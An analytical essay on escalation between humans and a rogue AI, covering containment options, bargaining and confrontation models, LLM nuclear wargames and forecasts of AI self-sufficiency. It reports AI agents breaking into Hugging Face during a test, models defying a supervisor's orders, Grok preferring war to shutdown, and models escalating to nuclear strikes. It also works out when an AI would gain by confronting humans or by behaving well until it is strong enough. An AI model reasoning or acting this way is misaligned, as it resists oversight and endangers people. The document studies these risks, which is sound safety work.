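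Engineers could also disconnect the internet's physical links, but they couldn't disconnect them all quickly, because networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some traffic would still get through by other routes. Any internet shutdown would also only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove it without using the internet to organise the search.

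Vermeer's remaining option is to use specialised AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed, while "hunter/killer AI" would look for its copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other two options, though they are highly speculative. The defenders could give their AI whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to scrounge for computing power. But a tightly restricted hunter may lose to an unrestricted opponent, and loosening its restrictions may turn it into a second rogue AI, so raising s in this way also raises C.

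Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together in advance. But the scenario starts after the AI has spread everywhere, when a developer can no longer shut it down and an electricity company can no longer cut it off. In the three-round contest earlier, one sufficiently damaging rung protected the weaker party on every rung below it, unless the stronger party could skip that rung. A power cut could protect humans in the same way, even if an internet shutdown would be useless, as long as the AI can't spread before anyone thinks of cutting the power.

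### Whom should humans escalate against?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency," which RAND ran four times in 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. At their next meeting, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world, and had begun to take over factories.

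The participants' preferred response in the first meeting depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

Doubt about whether the culprit is a rogue AI or a rival state can keep humans on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder.

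| Response | Result if an AI did it | Result if the rival did it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate suspect data centres | 4 | 4 |
| Open the networks to joint action with the rival | 10 | −20 |
| Mobilise against the rival | −30 | 10 |

Isolating some data centres and waiting for more evidence brings the government 4. If q is the probability that an AI did it, joint action brings 10q − 20(1 − q) on average, which is better than 4 only when q is above 80 per cent. Mobilising is better than 4 only when q is below 15 per cent. Between those values, the government does best to isolate and wait. An AI could therefore escape the stronger responses for a while even if it could not withstand them.

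The participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

By the second meeting, participants in all four runs knew the AI was responsible and wanted to attack it, but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but thought the government was poorly equipped to do so. It would need help from the companies that made and ran the machines, some of them foreign. The AI never communicated, so participants had to guess its goals. It is very hard to threaten an opponent or offer it a deal without knowing its goals, and participants asked for better ways to understand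 a rogue AI's motives.

RAND's researchers wrote the scenario, kept the culprit secret and made the AI silent, so the exercise can't show how hard it would be to trace a real attack. It is better evidence of how much a government's choices depend on knowing who attacked, although 33 of the 50 participants were analysts and only seven were current or former senior officials of the kind they were playing. OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July 2026, four days after Hugging Face had announced it, which suggests that identifying an attacker can take time even in good conditions.

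### Would an AI see the same ladder?

The human escalation ladder ranks responses by how much they burden humans, which may not match how severe they are for the AI. An AI that wants to go on pursuing its present goals might see retraining, which humans usually consider mild, as one of the worst responses, because the retrained version would no longer pursue those goals. Another AI might care only about finishing today's task and be indifferent to being deleted tomorrow.

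The philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks that differences like this could make conflict between humans and AIs unusually hard to avoid or limit. His paper *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025) starts from a standard account of why most disputes don't end in war. Two sides want shares of something worth 1, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of it. If each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Both sides would therefore prefer any split that gives each more than 0.4 to a war.

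Such a deal may disappear if the sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks its own chance is 70 per cent, each expects 0.56 from fighting. Together they would accept no less than 1.12, but there is only 1 to divide. With these losses from fighting, no deal can satisfy both sides once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 per cent.

Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind. Multiple-choice test scores are little help in predicting who would win a conflict. Nobody has fought such a war before, and researchers understand little of how AI systems arrive at their plans. Humans may also dismiss the idea that an AI could fight at all, and either side may bluff. The July agents are a small example of misjudgement by AIs. Many of them kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answers they needed, and gained nothing by it, because they misunderstood how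 OpenAI would grade the test.

Changes in power can also prevent a bargain. Suppose that humans would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only 10 per cent next year. There is a prize of 1 each year, and a war now would decide who gets both, again with a fifth destroyed. By fighting now, humans expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28. If they keep the peace, they get at most 1 this year, and next year the AI need offer only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, for a total of 1.08. So they fight, even if the AI offers them all of this year's prize. The AI could promise them more next year, but nothing would make it keep the promise. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Goldstein thinks a bargain over an off switch is difficult for a related reason, since an AI that accepts the switch becomes weaker in every later dispute.

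Two sides already in conflict need some way to limit it. Goldstein takes from Schelling the idea of a focal point, an obvious place to stop that each side expects the other to respect. Armies have stopped at rivers and borders, and they have fought without using nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. If the other side holds back with probability r, the expected payoff is 0.4r for holding back and 0.3r + 0.1(1 − r) for fighting without limits, so holding back is better only if r is more than a half.

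Rivers and borders help give humans confidence that a limited conflict will stay limited, partly because each side can retaliate in kind. One country spares the other's cities and hopes the other will spare its own. An AI may have no cities or civilians of its own for humans to spare. Its data centres may be in the middle of human cities, where humans couldn't attack them without endangering one another. Goldstein fears that a limited conflict would escalate towards total war if the two sides had nothing comparable to protect.

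Today's AIs may know more about people than this argument assumes. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including the history of warfare and, very probably, Schelling's work. They can recognise a border or a ban on poison gas as a stopping place. But recognising a limit doesn't give them a reason to respect it, and Goldstein's point about answering in kind still applies.

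Humans could make some of their responses clearer in advance. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing "price lists" for hostile acts. A list might match each human city to a particular cluster of computers, so that the AI would know what it stood to lose by attacking the city. This would work only if the AI cared about that cluster and believed the threat.

An escalation ladder that the two sides interpret differently is therefore a poor tool for threats and bargains. It can still be a good list of ways to stop an AI, because cutting the power works whether or not the AI understands why humans did it. Shared understanding matters most when humans can't physically stop the misconduct and have to persuade the AI to stop or at least hold back.

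Goldstein's analysis also covers only AIs with roughly human-level power, because much weaker ones pose little threat and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. If capabilities grow as quickly as Goldstein fears, AIs may not stay in that range for long.

### The case against AI dominance

An AI would have escalation dominance only if it could defeat every response available to humans. At present humans have several that would work, because AI depends on people for almost everything physical. One company's factories in Taiwan produce most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, makes. People also run the power stations, repair the cooling systems and replace broken parts.

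Some of these supplies matter sooner than others. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have 59 per cent of them after five years, so withholding new chips would mainly stop it from growing. Losing electricity would matter much sooner, because a data centre's backup generators commonly have fuel for only a day or two.

An AI's independence is the share of its full output that it could keep up without human labour, institutions or infrastructure. For today's AIs, that share would probably fall close to zero within weeks, because electricity grids need constant attention. Vermeer's scenario assumes an AI that has spread around the world and can survive and function without human maintainers, which no current AI can do. RAND's gloomy findings about the top rungs are therefore a warning about possible future systems, and they describe present ones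 poorly.

Dependence also weakens the threats that an AI could make. In the earlier contest of nerves, a party with 10 to gain and 100 to lose would accept at most about a 9 per cent risk of disaster. An AI that threatened to destroy the electricity grid it needs would be in a similar position. A pandemic that killed the engineers would eventually stop its computers too. An AI that planned carefully and wanted to keep running would avoid such disasters, so humans would have good reason to doubt its threats to cause them.

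It might cause one by accident, though. The July agents knocked out a service they were using themselves, which drew the attention of OpenAI's security staff. Dependence gives an AI a reason for restraint, but the AI has to notice the reason and care about it.

AIs also might not act together. Goldstein describes how they might learn to, starting with strikes at the companies that employ them and then setting up shared funds and mutual protection. They might not need a government of their own, because loosely organised groups can fight a civil war. But all this takes coordination, which humans could make harder. Schelling pointed out that a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs, so that they think differently and find it harder to act together.

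In July, copies of one model did most of the damage, but the agents were far from united. Some divided up the work and called themselves a "swarm". Others got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. These divisions are encouraging because humans may find allies among the AIs. But the agents that cooperated still broke into another company, so a rogue group doesn't need every AI on its side.

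The most serious weakness in the case against AI dominance is that humans don't all act together. An AI needs people to supply its electricity and repairs, but a single government that found it valuable enough to protect could keep the power on even if every other government wanted it off. The others would then have to choose between tolerating the AI and attacking a state. The AI would be relying on its protector's ability to escalate against other states, and might have very little power to escalate by itself.

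## How have AI models behaved in escalation wargames?

An AI able to escalate against humans might still back down, so its willingness to escalate needs separate evidence. Most of the evidence so far comes from wargames in which language models play national leaders in a crisis. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed of these for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), setting OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another in simulated nuclear crises.

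### How Payne's game worked

Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One model led Alpha, which had 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology. The other led Beta, which had 347 warheads and a much larger army. The game cast Alpha's leader as cautious and worried about looking weak, and Beta's as cunning and unpredictable.

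On every turn both models chose from the same 30 options, which Payne adapted from Kahn's ladder. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The other 21 ran from a diplomatic protest, through conventional war and nuclear threats, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

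The models moved simultaneously, so each had to predict the other's move rather than react to it. A model first assessed the situation in writing and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do, which was its signal, and separately chose its real action. The two didn't have to match, so a model could promise restraint and attack, or threaten an attack and do little. Its opponent saw both afterwards and could use the record to decide how much to trust the next signal.

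Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level option, which could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with an option one to three rungs higher. Only the model whose choice was replaced was told. These accidents are a crude version of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". At least one occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering it.

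The side that took the more severe action on a turn gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points ended the game.

### Nobody gave in

Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent de-escalate. Opponents did so after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. For cases where a model used a nuclear weapon, Payne gives a rate of 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28) in an appendix. It is hard to tell from these rates alone whether nuclear actions made de-escalation less likely, because opponents may have de-escalated just as rarely after conventional attacks.

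No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Models de-escalated only by fighting less hard. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. Training may have left the models able to escalate but not to capitulate, or they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules suggest a simpler explanation, that refusing to concede was often good play. A model that conceded would usually lose territory because its opponent's action would be more severe, and it would gain nothing for ending the war early or saving its cities. Several scenario texts also warned that backing down would make allies defect or invite challenges around the world.

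Payne's winners therefore never got the surrender that escalation dominance is supposed to bring. They took territory turn by turn until the game stopped.

### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

GPT-5.2 played very differently in open-ended games than in games with a deadline. Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline would win.

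| GPT-5.2 | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses against the other models | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Against Claude | 0–3 | 3–0 |
| Against Gemini | 0–1 | 3–2 |
| Games in which it used nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Average severity of its actions | 78 | 200 |

An 80 on this scale is a full conventional assault, and a 175 is moving tactical nuclear weapons to the front.

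According to Payne, GPT-5.2 held nuclear superiority in the open-ended games, with 57 per cent of the two sides' combined nuclear power, but lost all four. It signalled restraint and acted on it, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. Deadlines made it ready to use its weapons, without giving it better ones. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", launched a tactical strike and won.

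That is evidence for dominance by willingness, because GPT-5.2's capabilities stayed the same while its behavior and results changed. Payne concludes that capability without willingness brings no strategic benefit. Similarly, Claude wrote in its private notes on one game that GPT-5.2 had escalation dominance because it was "willing to accept higher risks than I am".

The evidence that capability didn't matter is weaker. Territory depended mainly on whose action was more severe, while the size of the forces mostly affected how fast they wore down. If Beta, with 347 warheads, threatened a nuclear strike while Alpha, with 1,944, held military exercises, Beta would gain ground. These rules would favour the side more willing to escalate, whoever was playing. The 57 per cent figure also can't apply to all four defeats. In its note about risk, Claude describes itself as the declining hegemon, which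 was Alpha's role in that scenario, so GPT-5.2 must have been playing Beta, which had the smaller arsenal.

How much can 12 games show? If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among them, the chance of all six landing in the eight deadline games would be

C(8, 6) / C(12, 6) = 28 / 924,

or about 3 per cent. So the reversal probably wasn't luck. Nor was it just a change of opponents. GPT-5.2 did meet Gemini more often in the deadline games, but its record against Claude alone went from 0–3 to 3–0.

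The deadline may not have been the cause, though, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. The open-ended games were about nervous allies and rising powers. The deadline games included an enemy about to launch a nuclear first strike and a plot to overthrow the government, in which the prompt told the model that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Doing so would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

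All-out nuclear war broke out three times, twice because of the accident rule. In those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and a campaign of tactical strikes, and the program turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. A LessWrong critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's chart of nuclear use counts the accidents along with the models' own decisions. Payne does distinguish them in the text, and points out that GPT-5.2 chose to stop short of all-out war both times. Under pressure, GPT-5.2 seems to have escalated further but kept some restraint.

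### Where does the escalation come from?

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found language models escalating before Payne did. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, they tested five earlier models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, eight copies of one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

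*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a later wargame with different results. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a disputed border, and the AI players set their own aims. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without the demonstrations. In a third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

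The extra weapons gave Red more options and the instruction made winning matter more to it, but only the instruction led to nuclear use. League and Dawson suggest that escalation in such games may come from the objectives designers set and not from the models' own dispositions. They ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have shown this. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's had to pick from a menu, which might explain part of the difference.

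Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation to their training data. Models learn about nuclear strategy from writers such as Schelling, Kahn and Jervis, who wrote much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, where they don't become training data. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide data about models, not about human crises. This is a serious objection to using the games to plan for war, but not to using them to study AI.

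The two explanations are compatible, and a third experiment suggests that both are partly right. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same instruction to win and the same decision. Each model advised Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, against Beta, which had none and couldn't retaliate. It was the last of ten rounds, and launching would guarantee victory. The shared objective doesn't fully explain the models' choices, because when neither side was ahead, GPT-5.2 launched in every English-language run and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. When Alpha was about to lose, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of English-language runs.

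Even a single model's willingness to launch can vary with language. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in no Japanese ones. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese.

Some of the models' escalation may come from the crisis scenarios, since people escalate in them too. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of students in four simulations, three of which had a second round. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The models mostly justified these actions in terms of cooperation and stability. The models' choices matched the students' between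 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round and less often in the second.

### Contrary results

Simple instructions can reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model that had little safety training. When they asked it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. The model still escalated somewhat over the 14 days, and an AI acting against its operators might not follow their prompt.

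Models also rarely escalated in Payne's own earlier paper, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), where they chose the "escalate" option once in more than 700 decisions in geopolitical scenarios.

The largest contrary result comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI. The study put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time and nuclear threats 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

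Payne found a much higher rate than this, with nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, but part of the gap arises because each game contains many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions a turn. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games with 31 decisions would include it. The rest of the gap must come from the models or from how the researchers set up the tests. GPT-5.2 is a useful comparison because three of the studies measured how often it used nuclear weapons.

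| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis, with "no escalation" among the answers | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear-armed opponent | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Defeat at a fixed turn unless it gained ground | 100% of games |
| Touchent | The last round, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |

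GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons most readily when it had a contest to win and little or no time left. Desperation can't be the whole reason, because in Touchent's test it almost always launched even when it was about to win. It had every advantage there, and the prompt mentioned no downside to launching. It had also held back in Payne's open-ended games, where its opponent could strike back. A model's restraint against an equal may therefore not extend to a helpless opponent, which is the worrying case if an AI ever gains dominance.

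Jensen and colleagues found that pressure in the wording of their questions had a smaller effect. Telling GPT-5.2 that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised its rate of nuclear threats and use by only 4.2 percentage points. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. A single run of a wargame is therefore weak evidence about a model.

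All these tests also become outdated quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced the models Payne used, and a newer or related model may behave differently. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test of newer models, Fitoussi (2026) asked them whether to destroy a missile battery when the strike would kill as many enemy civilians as it would save at home. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

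### From playing a president to facing a sanction

In Payne's game, a person gave the model a country, an arsenal and a reason to win, and the model had nothing of its own at stake. An AI whose developer wanted to retrain or withdraw it might have something to lose, if it cared about continuing as it was. It would also have no arsenal unless it had acquired one, and its opponent would be a developer or a government whose possible responses would be quite different from those in the game. So wins in these games are no evidence that an AI could dominate human institutions, and they don't show how much risk an AI would take to avoid a sanction.

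Role-play may exaggerate how readily a model would launch a nuclear strike. Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A model that refuses the direct question but launches in the game might behave differently again in a real conflict.

The games are still relevant to real behaviour because AI agents doing real work also get their goals and deadlines from written instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did real damage while trying to do well on a test. If an instruction to win makes a model more aggressive in a wargame, a similar instruction could plausibly do so elsewhere, at least until the model recognises that the harm is real.

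Two tests come closer to a conflict between an AI and the people in charge of it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on 12 models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning didn't prevent this. This is evidence that a model may disobey an order, but not that it would hold out against a punishment. Fitoussi reports that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would rather drag its country into war than be switched off. Here the punishment falls on the AI itself, but one informal test with an imaginary war is very weak evidence that Grok would resist a real shutdown.

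Wargames are better at revealing dangerous behaviour than at ruling it out. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that researchers should use open-ended wargames as stress tests, not as proof that a model is safe. For example, anyone who had watched only GPT-5.2's open-ended games against Claude and Gemini would have worried that it was too passive.

A more direct experiment would give an AI agent a task in a closed environment and then threaten it with increasingly severe restrictions. The agent would need to be able to comply or resist, and complying would have to leave it with something worth having, unlike the concessions in Payne's game. Researchers could then vary how well resistance worked. If the agent complied even when it could have won, that would show it wasn't willing to escalate, whereas complying only when resistance was hopeless would mean it was yielding to human capability.

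## How large a capability gap would give an AI escalation dominance?

Benchmark scores can't show how large the gap must be, because an AI could outscore people on every test and still stop working when they cut off its electricity. Benchmarks also tend to overstate AI's abilities. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that many cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Their research group, Epoch AI, tested the leading models on its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of people. The best two averaged 65 per cent.

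Escalation dominance depends on how much of its output an AI could keep up without people, and on how much harm people could do to it compared with what it can produce, so even a score of 100 per cent wouldn't show that an AI had it.

### What an AI would pay to keep people working

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) combines these two quantities in a formula. The paper models how humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and whether humans can end up better off than they were before AI. If the AI doesn't care about humans at all, it will leave them resources only to keep their help or to avoid the harm they could do.

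Let x be the humans' share, and measure the AI's output as a fraction of the most it could produce with all the resources and full human help. If the two sides agree, the AI has 1 − x of the resources and produces 1 − x. If they fall out, it has everything but produces only θ, its independence, and humans then destroy a further γ. The AI prefers to agree as long as 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, so the most it would ever leave to humans is 1 − θ + γ. That sum is the humans' leverage. If they need a share x_h to be as well off as before AI, they can do better than that only if

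1 − θ + γ > x_h.

The formula assumes that humans can't destroy more than the AI would have left, so γ is at most θ.

In the version that Mohseni uses for calculations, AI also makes people more productive. If they can produce four times as much from the same resources, they need only a quarter of those resources to be as well off as before, so x_h is 0.25. Suppose γ is 0.1. An AI with θ at 0.5 would have 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if it fell out with humans and 0.75 if it left them a quarter of the resources, so it would rather leave them the quarter. With θ at 0.9, it would rather fall out with them, because it would then have 0.8 instead of 0.75.

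| The AI | θ | γ | Leverage | Enough for x_h = 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half independent | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Nearly independent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| Fully independent, with an output of 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fully independent, with an output of 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |

The AI's capability doesn't appear in the formula. If θ and γ stay the same, an AI that produces a thousand times as much also loses a thousand times as much when people stop helping it.

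Capability matters when the harm humans can do is fixed in size. In the last two rows they can destroy one unit of output, so γ is 1 divided by the AI's maximum output. It falls to 0.25 when that output reaches 4, and from then on humans can't secure the quarter they need. In this example, humans therefore can't control a fully independent AI with an output of 5, but they can control an AI with an output of 5,000 that can't run without them.

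With enough leverage, humans could get a good deal, but they might not, because a breakdown would hurt them too. Suppose they would lose 80 per cent of what they had before AI. In the same example, they would then prefer even 4 per cent of the resources to a breakdown. An AI that could dictate terms would offer little more than that, unless it had to offer more to keep human labour and infrastructure going.

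Mohseni traces an illustrative path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together. Humans fall below their pre-AI level when the AI's independence is only about 34 per cent, although their leverage would have been enough to prevent this until 67 per cent. The figures depend on numbers Mohseni chose, but they illustrate a general problem. Humans can lose a bargain while they still have the power to do the AI great harm, because using that power would also hurt them more than they are willing to accept.

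### Deterring a single act

Mohseni's condition is a test of human welfare and doesn't show whether humans could deter an AI from a particular act, although the same quantities help to answer that question. The nearly independent AI in the table would lose 20 per cent of its output in a complete breakdown. The threat of a breakdown could deter it from stealing data worth 5 per cent of its output, if it believed that humans would carry out the threat over a data theft, but not from taking resources worth 25 per cent.

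So an AI can have escalation dominance in a dispute over one thing and lack it in a dispute over another. This is the condition from the three-round contest, with the stake as V and the humans' leverage as the largest c they can impose.

Humans could also do well with no leverage. An AI might care about them, or it might get everything it wants without touching anything they have. Mohseni accepts the second possibility but thinks it unlikely for an AI that can always use more resources to pursue its goals.

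### Does leverage have to fall?

Mohseni assumes that human leverage falls as AI becomes more capable, and says the model doesn't prove this. Part of the assumption is that AI becomes more independent of people, which might not happen if the economy keeps creating new tasks that only people can do.

The other is that γ shrinks because the AI's output grows faster than the harm humans can do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises a similar worry about states. If powerful AI brings enormous economic growth, a penalty that looks very large today might look trivial to a government that has such AI.

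This argument is convincing for harm of a fixed size, such as the loss of one data centre, but other kinds of harm grow with their target. A flaw in software that all the AI's data centres use might halve its output, however large that output is. To protect itself from this kind of harm, the AI would have to vary its designs, suppliers and locations as it grew, so that its data centres didn't all share the same weakness.

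Growth could also help humans by making their needs easier to meet. If AI made people a hundred times as productive, x_h would be 0.01, and a leverage of 0.2 would be plenty. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce those needs only up to a point. The paper adds that an AI that doesn't care about humans has no reason to meet even a small need once they have lost their leverage. Both replies are sound, but the second applies only after that loss. Until then, a lower x_h would let humans manage with much less leverage.

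### When would an AI gamble on taking control?

We can't tell from the AI's leverage whether it would win a fight. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the same conflict as a choice by the AI. The AI gets a reward r for each time step it runs. While it cooperates, humans may shut it down permanently at each step, with probability p. If it confronts them instead, it gives up one step's reward and incurs a one-off cost C, but never faces shutdown again.

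The AI values later rewards less than earlier ones. It multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor, β, for each step that it has to wait. With β at 0.99, a reward 69 steps away is worth about half as much as one now. Over the long run, cooperating is worth

r / (1 − β(1 − p))

and confronting is worth

βr / (1 − β) − C.

With r at 1, β at 0.99 and p at 1 per cent, cooperating yields 50.25 and confronting yields 99 − C. Confronting is therefore better for the AI if C, the loss from confrontation, is below about 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. A less patient AI would give up much less for its safety. With β at 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk of shutdown, the limit is about 3.7.

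Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which leaves out the part of the problem where a capability gap matters most. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q, and that failure means immediate shutdown. If there is no other penalty, confronting is worth 99q, which exceeds the 50.25 from cooperating only when q is above about 51 per cent. The table shows how this threshold changes with the risk the AI faces while it cooperates.

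| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating at β = 0.99 | Chance of success needed at β = 0.99 | Chance of success needed at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% | Never worthwhile |
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% | Never worthwhile |
| 5% | 16.8 | 17% | 77% |

If the patient AI faces a 5 per cent risk of shutdown however well it behaves, an attack is worthwhile with only a 17 per cent chance of success. That is far from escalation dominance, since humans would win about five times out of six, but the AI attacks because it expects to lose nearly everything anyway. The capability gap that makes an attack worthwhile can therefore be much smaller than the gap needed for dominance, and developers who replace their models every few months may be making it smaller still.

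An AI that expects to become stronger also has a reason to wait. Suppose it would have a 40 per cent chance of success now and a 90 per cent chance in 20 steps, with β at 0.99 and p at 1 per cent. Attacking now is worth about 40, never attacking about 50, and waiting to attack about 76, after allowing for the risk of shutdown in the meantime. Good behaviour by such an AI would show only that attacking was not yet its best option.

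These results apply to an AI that cares about its own future rewards and sees nothing wrong with harming people. Saklakov expects most misaligned AIs to avoid shutdown, relying on a theorem by Turner and colleagues about randomly drawn goals. But developers don't draw goals at random, and training might produce an AI that cares about little besides finishing its current task. In the model, that AI would have a low β and rarely confront anyone. Saklakov represents an AI with good values by making C enormous, and notes that strong enough controls could have a similar effect by penalizing confrontation or making it likely to fail.

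### How independent is AI now?

In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain its power stations and buildings, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Such a population would be fully independent, so θ would be 1 in Mohseni's terms.

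AI is a very long way from this today. In an interview with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Twenty million would be about 0.25% of humanity. An AI would therefore need the cooperation of only a small fraction of people, but these people have particular skills and are spread across mines, factories and power grids around the world.

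They disagree widely about how soon this will change. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, give these forecasts:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | Not given | Less than 10% |
| Middle estimate | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | Not given | 10–20% |

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Factories were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but Cotra conceded that these weren't yet very useful. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good enough AI to control them. If so, the robots already on sale will become useful as AI improves, and manufacturers can make more of them each year.

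Lee thinks the bodies are a problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. A person can also work for decades and heals after a cut, whereas a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. Six years earlier, Lee had seen small delivery robots working well on a university campus and had expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but they still aren't everywhere.

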